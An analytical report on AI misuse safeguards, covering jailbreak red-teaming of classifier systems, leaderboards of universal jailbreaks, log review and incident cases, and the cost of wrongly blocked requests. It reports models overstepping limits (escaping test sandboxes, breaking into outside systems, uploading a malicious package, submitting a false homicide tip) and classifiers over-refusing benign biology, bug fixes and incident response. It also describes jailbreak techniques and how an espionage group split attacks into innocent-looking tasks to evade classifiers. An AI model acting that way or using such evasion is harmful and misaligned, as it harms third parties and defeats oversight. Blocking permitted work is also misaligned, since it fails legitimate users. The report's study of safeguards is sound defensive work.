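### One break in 198,000 attempts

Red-teamers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the finished system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability after 30 hours of work, but no universal jailbreak.

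| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval for the rate | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
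| Probe and classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The rates, costs and refusals come from Cunningham and colleagues. The intervals follow from the counts, assuming that breaks occur independently and at a constant rate.

The finished system needs 3.5% of the computing power of the old pair of detectors, and Anthropic estimates that it would add only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The lower cost also helps security, because a company can afford to run a cheap safeguard on all its traffic.

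The gain in robustness is much less certain, because the finished system's rate is estimated from a single high-risk vulnerability. The interval for that rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts, which includes the old system's rate of 0.0187. If the finished system were as easy to break as the old one, red-teamers would find an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because red-teamers refine the same idea over many attempts, so the attempts aren't independent.

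The four systems also guarded three different Claude models. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced half of the forbidden questions, gave participants sample questions with marking schemes, and raised the top reward to $35,000. Those changes probably helped the attackers, which would make the new system's result more impressive. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that answered only some of the questions, and participants may have put less effort into those attacks. The finished system may well be the hardest to break, but the counts aren't enough to show that.

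Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in the January 2025 paper to 0.05%. But its more recent pair of detectors already had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the drop from there is about a third. The two intermediate designs had even lower refusal rates than the finished one, but Anthropic accepted a few more refusals in return for a system that uses much less compute.

In its announcement, Anthropic calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that the system refused. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the number is not a false positive rate. An average over all traffic can also hide frequent refusals for the few people whose jobs involve dangerous biology.

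### What outside testers found

Anthropic designed these tests and paid the people who took part, so outside evidence is particularly useful. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on two years of work with leading developers. The institute's red-teamers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. The jailbroken systems reliably gave forbidden information, with about the same accuracy as a similar model without safeguards.

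But breaking the safeguards became much harder. The institute compares two unnamed models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second model's took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. Two models can't establish a general trend, and biological misuse is among the best-defended fields, but the comparison does show that a developer can make safeguards take an expert far longer to break.

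The institute often found safeguards in other fields much easier to break. One reason is that a developer may build a classifier for only one kind of danger. Another is that some subjects have fewer harmless uses, so a developer can block more without hurting honest users. That is harder to do with questions like the programmer's about a security flaw.

More capable models were not better protected. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness across the models in a public attack competition. A stronger model can even be easier to attack if its classifier doesn't improve too, because the attacker can communicate with the model in a language or code that the classifier can't interpret. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort developers put into them.

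### Four models under the same attacks

The FAR.AI leaderboard supports that explanation. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, attacked the leading models of four companies under similar conditions in June and July 2026. It already had some experience with these defences, since Anthropic thanks it for red-teaming earlier versions of its classifiers.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. The blocks include fictional framings, false claims of authority and ways of encoding text, and can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer chose. The tests covered five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks.

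FAR.AI first tested each combination on eight harmful requests per field. Combinations that worked on at least half were tested on 24 more, and those that passed that round were tested on the full set of 72. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one field.

Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way costs about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Combinations chosen by an expert raised the counts to 385 out of 500 for Grok and 231 out of 500 for Gemini, but still produced none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI also held up.

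*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, estimates that an attacker would have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for either of the two strongest models by this method. It also wrongly claims that $58 bought an attack on Grok that worked in every field. According to the technical report, a jailbreak needed to work in only one field to count, and none of the expert's combinations was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology.

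All the dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

Finding no jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations is also limited evidence, because the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, about 300,000 of 100 million combinations would work.

FAR.AI's automatic grader missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks when the researchers compared it with human judgements of 600 responses. If it missed them evenly, an attack that worked on every request would score only about 76%, barely enough to count as universal. In biology, where the grader missed 33%, the same attack would score about 67% and would not count. The published totals are therefore probably too low. Timm and colleagues found no sign that these errors change the ranking, and the errors are unlikely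 to account for a gap as large as the one between 63 and zero.

The more important limit is that FAR.AI used only static attacks, which don't change in response to what the model does. It left out methods that repeatedly query a model and adjust the attack until it works, because they would have cost too much across the whole test. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models. The experts who broke Anthropic's two-stage cascade had automated tools, and the UK institute's red-teamers could spend hours on one system. In 2026, a bypass of Fable 5's classifiers led to the model's suspension.

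The results are fairly consistent. The strongest safeguards now stop low-effort, widely known attacks, but skilled people with time and good tools can still get through. Such safeguards are still worth having, because many would-be attackers lack both the skill and the patience to get past them. The Cognitive Revolution's interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, introduces him as someone who until recently doubted that effective defences were possible.

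The leaderboard can't show how much of the difference between systems comes from classifiers, because FAR.AI sent its attacks through each company's API and so tested trained refusals and runtime checks together. Timm and colleagues point out that the strongest systems appear to come from more than a year of work on layered defences, including Anthropic's classifiers. That explanation is plausible and consistent with Sharma and colleagues' test with and without classifiers, but Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol probably also differ from Grok and Gemini in their training.

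### A minimum standard

One company's excellent classifier does limited good if another company offers a similarly capable model with weak safeguards, because an attacker who fails with Claude can try Grok. To address this, FAR.AI proposes that every leading model meet its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks reliably gets practical help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons.

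Timm and colleagues recommend several ways to meet the standard. A developer can monitor the model's written reasoning and activations, filter requests and answers separately, and train the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's. It should also test jailbreaks in combination, because they often work better together. Other companies already run such defences on public models, so FAR.AI regards failure as a sign of too little investment. It doesn't treat meeting the standard as proof of safety, because the standard leaves out the adaptive attacks that work best against strong systems.

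The standard is a sensible minimum for hosted models, though it can't do as much for open-weight ones. Artificial Analysis accounts for this difference in *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a safety index for AI models. The firm tests closed models through the developers' own services, with whatever safeguards those include. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without any classifiers, because a motivated attacker could do the same.

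### Results from late 2026

Newer models have replaced the ones on FAR.AI's first leaderboard. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has results for 54 models on jailbreak attacks seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026, it reported that a single attempt at chemical misuse had a 1.4% chance of jailbreaking OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance of jailbreaking Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological misuse, the chance for Neon was 6.2%.

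These numbers are consistent with FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreaks in an earlier OpenAI model. Gray Swan measures how often an attempt succeeds, whereas FAR.AI looks for one method that works on most requests in a field. Somebody planning a weapon needs correct answers to many questions, so a universal jailbreak is more useful to them than an occasional success.

Even a small chance of getting past a classifier adds up over repeated attempts, as it does with trained refusals. But on a hosted model, the failed attempts stay in the logs, where a reviewer could notice them and close the account.

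## What can action after the fact still prevent?

Action after the fact comes once the model has answered, so its value depends on how long the user needs to use the answer to cause harm. A person planning a shooting may take months, but a hacker may need only an afternoon. A sexualised picture of a real person does damage as soon as other people see it.

### From a log entry to a recall

Each step in the chain has its own trigger and needs its own records.

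| Step | Usual trigger | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Log review | A schedule, an automatic flag or news of an incident | Requests, answers and any actions an agent took |
| Investigation | A flag or pattern that looks serious | Account history, and details that link one account to another |
| Ban | A finding that the user broke the rules | The evidence, and some way of recognising the same user again |
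| Warning or police referral | A danger to someone outside the company | The conversation, and enough about the user or target to act on |
| Takedown | Usually a complaint | The file's location, and a digital fingerprint for finding copies |
| Model withdrawal | A fault in the model itself | Which version was running, with which settings and safeguards |

People can't read every stored conversation, so log review, also called offline monitoring, usually starts with an automatic scan. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an unusually large search, covering about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what a model read, wrote and did. Anthropic was looking for more cases in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of outside organisations during security tests that should have had no internet connection. The first scan picked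 out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

An earlier, narrower search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four incidents. Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it relied on an AI agent to find the transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the set in August, while gathering material for the independent evaluator METR, and found a break-in from January. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 90 days, the record of that break-in would have been gone. But when transcripts come from customers, long storage means keeping the private conversations of many people who have done nothing wrong.

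Transcripts may not be enough either. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the tests and who was responsible for reviewing them. Network logs, which record the connections a computer makes, could have shown a supposedly isolated model contacting the outside world, whatever its transcript contained. According to the letter, Anthropic had left the same question unanswered once before.

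Once a company knows about a problem in its own tests, it can act quickly. Anthropic began its review on July 23, 2026 and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. But the earliest incident the review found dated from April, so detection took about three months. After a similar incident with an internal research model, OpenAI quarantined the model and held back its largest planned training run, according to the Casar letter. Both companies could do this because they controlled every copy of their models. A developer loses that control once it publishes a model's weights.

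### An espionage campaign made of routine requests

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

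The attackers got around Claude's training by posing as employees of security firms testing their clients' defences. Their software also divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Each job looked legitimate by itself, so a classifier that judged one exchange at a time had little evidence of an attack. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At the peak, the group was sending several requests a second, which no tester could do by hand.

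Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign, and banned accounts as it identified them. Its report doesn't include the campaign's start date, so the time from first misuse to detection is unknown. In one example from the report, Claude took one to four hours to scan a target, write an attack program and get inside, and a person spent two to ten minutes approving the result. In another, Claude took two to six hours to copy a company's user database, pick out the valuable parts and create a hidden account for getting back in. A reviewer who notices such an attack the next morning is too late to protect that target.

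The bans may well have protected organisations that the group hadn't yet reached, but they did much less for those it had already entered. Anthropic found evidence that the group had handed its access to other teams, which could use a stolen password or a hidden account without any help from Claude. Anthropic also notified affected organisations and the authorities, and shared information with other companies. For the organisations already breached, the warning mattered more than the bans, because only they could change the passwords and delete the accounts.

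Anthropic also improved its cyber classifiers and began work on systems to detect such attacks earlier. But it could see only what the group did with Claude. If the group moved to another company's model or an open-weight one, the bans caused it some delay and inconvenience.

### Tumbler Ridge: a ban without a call to the police

Action after the fact had far more time to work before the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's misuse detection systems flagged a ChatGPT account in June 2025 and that the company banned it. OpenAI did not tell the police. On February 10, 2026, the account's owner, by then 18, killed eight people and injured about 25 before killing herself. DW reports that the dead included her mother, her stepbrother, five schoolchildren and a teacher.

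The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national force, confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026). So OpenAI imposed a ban within a month of detection but took about eight months to refer the case to police.

OpenAI said the activity had not met its threshold for a referral, which required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. It also argued that reporting too readily does harm, since a visit from the police can be distressing. That concern is reasonable, because many people write violent fiction or vent their anger to a chatbot, and most of them are not dangerous.

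The people suing OpenAI allege that its own staff thought this case was different. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports the complaints' allegation that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat of gun violence against real people and recommended alerting the RCMP. The company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, allegedly overruled them. An earlier suit, covered by Courthouse News, claims that about a dozen employees saw an imminent risk. If these allegations are true, the monitoring and investigation both worked, and the failure was the managers' decision not to alert the RCMP.

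The attacker got around her ChatGPT ban by opening a second account, which OpenAI says it learned about only after the shooting. The plaintiffs allege that she used it to continue planning. To exclude a person rather than just close an account, a company needs a way to recognise them when they return, such as a verified identity or a payment card.

Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police would have needed legal grounds to act, and a chat log might not have provided them. But the police can find out things that OpenAI can't, such as whether a person has access to guns or has threatened anybody before, and they would have had eight months to check.

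OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police, and DW reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". OpenAI has since changed its referral rules. *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account* reports that the company says it would refer the June 2025 account to law enforcement if it discovered it today. The new rule should catch more real threats, but it will also send the police to more people who were never going to hurt anyone. One terrible case is good evidence that the old threshold was too high, but it is little help in deciding where to set the new one.

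Courts may have to decide how much a company owes to strangers whom its users threaten. *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (Michigan Public, 2026) describes an April 29 suit accusing OpenAI of negligence for not reporting the shooter's account. By September, 30 more plaintiffs had brought the total to 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). Eby said the new suits were filed because OpenAI had walked away from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

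In November, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the cases and keep the chats sealed. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports the company's argument that conversations with AI deserve the same constitutional protection as books and video games. But a California judge ordered the chats released, according to *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (CP24, 2026), which lists the British Columbia government among those now suing. The chats should help show how long the violent conversations went on before OpenAI's systems flagged them, and whether the threat looked credible at the time.

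### A false tip that went unnoticed for 72 days

OpenAI at least knew about the account it banned, but Anthropic took more than two months to learn that one of its models had sent false information to the police.

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test in which it made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page, on a Philadelphia police site, was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote in the form that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, then submitted it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the site contained no description of the killer. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but hadn't prohibited it from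 submitting forms.

According to the police, as reported in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and told them on October 7, nine days after that. Anthropic's own report dates the notice to October 8. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam and never reached the homicide investigators, not because of anything Anthropic did. Officials didn't explain why this happened. If a detective had read the tip first, 72 days would have been long enough to waste a lot of police time or throw suspicion on an innocent person.

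Much action after the fact depends on a complaint, and here nobody was in a position to complain. No user was watching, and the police had no reason to think that a machine had written the message. Automatic scans tend to find the kind of trouble their designers had in mind, so a search for break-ins can easily miss three polite sentences in a web form. Anthropic published the results of its 481-million-transcript search on September 9, almost three weeks before it discovered the tip.

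Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip alongside other cases in which Claude did things on real websites that it should not have done. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. It responded mostly by adding earlier safeguards. It cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and built tools to block such actions. According to Bot Mutiny, the tools blocked all the described cases in testing, though they were designed with those cases in mind. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

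### Taking down what is already public

Even an unusually quick takedown can come too late. In one of the break-ins during Anthropic's security tests, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public registry where programmers download Python code. Android Authority reports that the package stayed online for about an hour. In that time, 15 systems downloaded and ran it, and it exposed a security company's credentials. Removing the package prevented further downloads but didn't help the systems that had already run it.

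Images can spread just as fast, and the person in the picture can't reset anything afterwards. In early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real people. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, describes a widely promoted use of Grok to put people, including children, in bathing suits. The article is mainly about a lawsuit and doesn't say how many images were made or how long the abuse went on before xAI acted. But by the time anyone could complain about a picture, Grok had made it and someone had seen it, so the first part of the harm was already done.

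Minnesota has tried to address the problem earlier, with a law against "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude or sexualised images of real people. xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law on free-speech grounds. Federal law mostly applies once images are published. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, real or AI-generated, without their consent, and requires online platforms to remove such images on request.

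Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that websites, apps and online services that host user material must give people a way to report a nonconsensual intimate image. After a valid request, they have 48 hours to remove the image and any duplicates. A platform that fails to comply can face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing these duties on May 19, 2026. Victims can use a government website to report a platform that misses the deadline, as the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains. Shortly before enforcement began, the agency sent reminders to large companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026).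 Soon afterwards, it sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools, because they appeared to have no process for removal requests. These letters show that the agency is watching for compliance, but not yet that it will fine or sue a platform.

### What 48 hours costs

How much a 48-hour limit helps depends on how quickly people lose interest in an image. Suppose that the number of new views per hour halves every 12 hours. This rate is an assumption chosen for illustration, not a measurement. The share of all views that removal prevents is then

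share prevented = (1/2)^(*t*/12)

where *t* is the number of hours between publication and removal. At 48 hours, the number has halved four times, so removal prevents 1/16 of the views, or about 6%. The other 94% have already happened. Removal at 3 hours would prevent about 84%.

The result changes a lot with the assumed rate:

| Removal after publication | Views halve every 6 hours | Views halve every 12 hours | Views halve every 48 hours |
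|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 71% prevented | 84% prevented | 96% prevented |
| 24 hours | 6% | 25% | 71% |
| 48 hours | 0.4% | 6% | 50% |
| 72 hours | 0.02% | 2% | 35% |

The last row matters because the 48-hour legal deadline runs from a valid request, while views begin at publication. If a victim takes a day to find and report the image, a platform can comply with the law and still leave it up for 72 hours. At the middle rate, removal then prevents less than 2% of the views. If the victim finds out after a week, removal would prevent almost none of them.

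At the middle rate, a classifier that stopped one in ten abusive images before publication would prevent more views than removing every abusive image after 48 hours, assuming each image drew the same audience. This calculation leaves out the classifier's false positives.

Counting views understates the value of takedowns. An employer who searches a victim's name and finds the image two years later may do more harm than a hundred strangers who see it on the first day. People can also repost old images, so views don't always fall as smoothly as they do in the formula. The duty to remove duplicates helps with reposts. A late takedown is therefore still worth having, but it is a poor substitute for stopping the image from being made.

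### What later action does better

Action after the fact works best when a single request reveals little, as in the espionage campaign. Single requests can also reveal little in biology. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had cut off a group of researchers after their behaviour raised alarms about possible bioweapon work, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. Making a biological weapon takes laboratory work as well as a model's answers, so a ban is more likely to come in time than it is against a hacker.

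Investigators can also follow the same people from one campaign to the next. Malpedia, an online library of research on malicious software, links 37 numbered threat groups to Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026. A classifier that processes only one conversation cannot link it to a group whose methods the company already recognises.

Waiting for evidence is also easier on honest users. A programmer who asks about a flaw in their own code gets an answer straight away, and the company steps in only if something later suggests an attack. The company can still make mistakes, and a wrongful ban can harm someone far more than one blocked answer. But the company can base its decision on what the person did and reverse it on appeal.

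The threat of punishment may prevent some misuse before it starts, depending on who is considering it. A platform with a known address and a large income has good reason to fear a penalty of $53,088 per violation. If each ignored request counted as one violation, ignoring 100 would cost about $5.3 million. A ban is a much weaker threat to someone who can open another account in minutes. Neither penalties nor bans are likely to deter a state's spies, who expect to lose accounts, or an attacker who doesn't plan to survive.

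## How much legitimate use is blocked by mistake?

A company that acts after the fact can wait until someone's behaviour looks suspicious, but a runtime classifier has to assess each request as it arrives. Nearly all requests are harmless, so even a very accurate classifier can block more harmless requests than harmful ones.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

Suppose a service receives one million requests, 20 of them harmful. Its classifier blocks 19 of the 20, but also wrongly blocks 0.05% of the harmless requests, or about 500. Only 3.7% of its blocks are therefore correct. These numbers are invented, although Anthropic's probe-based system did mark 0.05% of real traffic for blocking.

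The general formula is

share of blocks that are correct = *hs* / (*hs* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

where *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *s* is the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. When *h* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *s*. Catching the twentieth harmful request would raise the share of correct blocks only to 3.8%. To make half of the blocks correct, the developer would have to cut the wrong ones from 500 to 19.

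A flag is still informative. In this example, a random request has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being harmful, and a flagged one about a 1 in 27 chance. Those odds justify looking more closely or passing the request to a weaker model, but not closing an account or calling the police. Nobody knows the true value of *h* for a real service, because a classifier's counts leave out the harmful requests it misses.

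### How an average hides the people it affects

A classifier can block few legitimate requests overall and still block many from one group. Suppose it mistakenly blocks 500 requests in a million, all from security engineers, who send 1% of the traffic. That is 5% of the engineers' 10,000 requests. An engineer who sends 40 requests a day loses two of them on average, while other users lose none and may not notice the problem.

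The unit of measurement can also hide how often legitimate use is blocked. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported the rate of interventions per session. *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the personal blog cozypet, points out that a session can be one typed question or an agent's eight-hour job with hundreds of steps. If each step has an independent 0.05% chance of a false alarm, a job with 200 steps has a 9.5% chance of at least one (1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). If the chance per step is 5%, almost every such job will have at least one.

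### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Developers knowingly accept some of these errors. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, without the cyber safeguards, to a small group of defenders. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* says Anthropic was cautious because Fable 5 without safeguards would be as good at hacking as Mythos, which the company had decided in April not to release to the public.

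Anthropic therefore set Fable 5's cyber classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that they miss fewer harmful ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this safety margin was much larger than in any earlier launch. The margin also helps against jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier may obtain only help that falls within the margin, which is unlikely to be dangerous.

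Anthropic trains the classifiers to separate four categories of cyber use:

| Category | Two examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a power or water system | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses); developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted people |
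| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging; installing security patches | Allow, though the margin will catch some |

The programmer who asks about a flaw in their own code could fall into three of these categories. Repairing a known flaw is benign. Finding one is low-risk if other public models could find it too, and high-risk if they couldn't. Writing an attack program to test the repair is high-risk. The rule about finding flaws makes sense because an attacker gains little from an answer another model would give, but it is hard to apply because nobody knows how difficult a flaw is to find until someone has found it.

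The high-risk category also makes mistakes harder to count. A penetration tester with a client's written permission is doing legitimate work, but a classifier that blocks the tester is working as Anthropic intended. A developer could therefore eliminate every false positive, as it defines them, and still block a whole profession's legitimate work.

### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. When they did, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, acknowledged to Fortune (2026) that the safeguards would block some harmless requests at first.

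Anthropic has since loosened the safeguards several times. In August, it cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic wrote in *Made with Fable 5.1* that users of its programming agent could expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session with that model. Fable 5.2 followed in November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that early testing recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

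If these reductions multiply, biology blocks are down to about 9% of their launch level (0.15 × 0.6). Cyber blocks are down to about 16% of their level just before Fable 5.1 (0.4 × 0.4), which a stricter classifier introduced in July had already raised. The cuts would be consistent with fallbacks in around 1% of sessions today. That is a rough estimate, because Anthropic measured the changes on different products and people may now use the model differently.

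Anthropic attributes part of the 60% drop in Fable 5.1 to a rule change that lets the model look for software flaws, though not write exploits for them. Its announcement describes the drop both as fewer false positives and as fewer interventions, which are different quantities because some interventions are correct.

A comparison with OpenAI suggests that Anthropic's early safety margin was wider than necessary. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that on a coding benchmark called FrontierBench, Anthropic's classifiers triggered 42% of the time before Opus 5 and 5% with it, while OpenAI's classifiers for GPT-5.6 Sol never triggered. Yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either Sol or Fable 5 among the static attacks it tried. Sol therefore seems to have withstood common attacks without interrupting this kind of coding. But this is only one benchmark, and FAR.AI didn't try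 adaptive attacks, which might have shown that one model was more robust than the other.

### What people were doing when the safeguards stopped them

Biology users faced the broadest restrictions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because the alternative was to delay the whole release by weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

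*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned test, gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. Each model got each question in a separate session.

| Subject | Blocked with Fable 5 | Blocked with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
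| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 |

One blocked question asked about natural selection in giraffes. The overall block rate of 36% means little, since it depends on how many biology questions the tester chose to include. With so few questions, the difference between school biology and virology could also be chance. But the difference between biology and mathematics is far too large to be chance, and it shows that the blocks were concentrated in biology, which the average hides. The tester calls this pattern a "mis-fire", whereas Anthropic describes a deliberate choice, but a student revising for an exam would have found the result equally unhelpful either way.

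Anthropic says that the August update should send far fewer educational questions and questions about symptoms or laboratory results to a weaker model. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to that model, so Fable remains unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

Professional testers encountered the same safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, collected their results. Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. The rate was about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. The rates differ so much because the tests contain different shares of science and security work, as do users' jobs.

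The effect of a block depends heavily on whether another model takes over. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when a block counted as a failure, so the fallback recovered most of the lost answers. It helped less on the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, but the pass rate was 17.6% for tasks in which the safeguards diverted work to Opus 4.8. Those tasks may also have been harder, so the safeguards may not account for the whole difference.

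Software that uses the model through an API gets no fallback unless the developer sets one up. In the MMLU test, blocks appeared as errors. The tester warns that one such error can halt a larger job that several agents share, so a single false positive may waste hours of correct work.

In security, the people blocked by mistake were often trying to fix flaws. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 2026), an engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product they were responsible for. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but then a safeguard stopped the work. The engineer switched to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the result.

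Anthropic lists fixing simple or already identified flaws as benign, so this block looks like a plain error. The engineer also complains that Claude won't help test whether published attack programs would work against the product. That refusal is harder to call an error. Defenders have good reasons to adapt an attack program, but doing so is exploit development, which Anthropic means to block for unverified users.

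The most serious case followed a break-in in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. *The safety penalty*, by Cisco's security research group Talos, gives a second-hand account of the response. During the live investigation, Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help analyse the break-in, and the model refused. Switching to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 delayed the company's response.

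Drawing on the official account, Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент* ("AI refused to investigate an incident") that Claude Opus and Fable refused much of the work because their safeguards treated taking an exploit apart almost like using one. Anthropic lists incident response and malware analysis as benign, so these refusals, which came when time mattered most, were mistakes by its own standard. Talos calls this friction the "safety penalty" and argues that analysts have to go back to doing the work by hand after every refusal.

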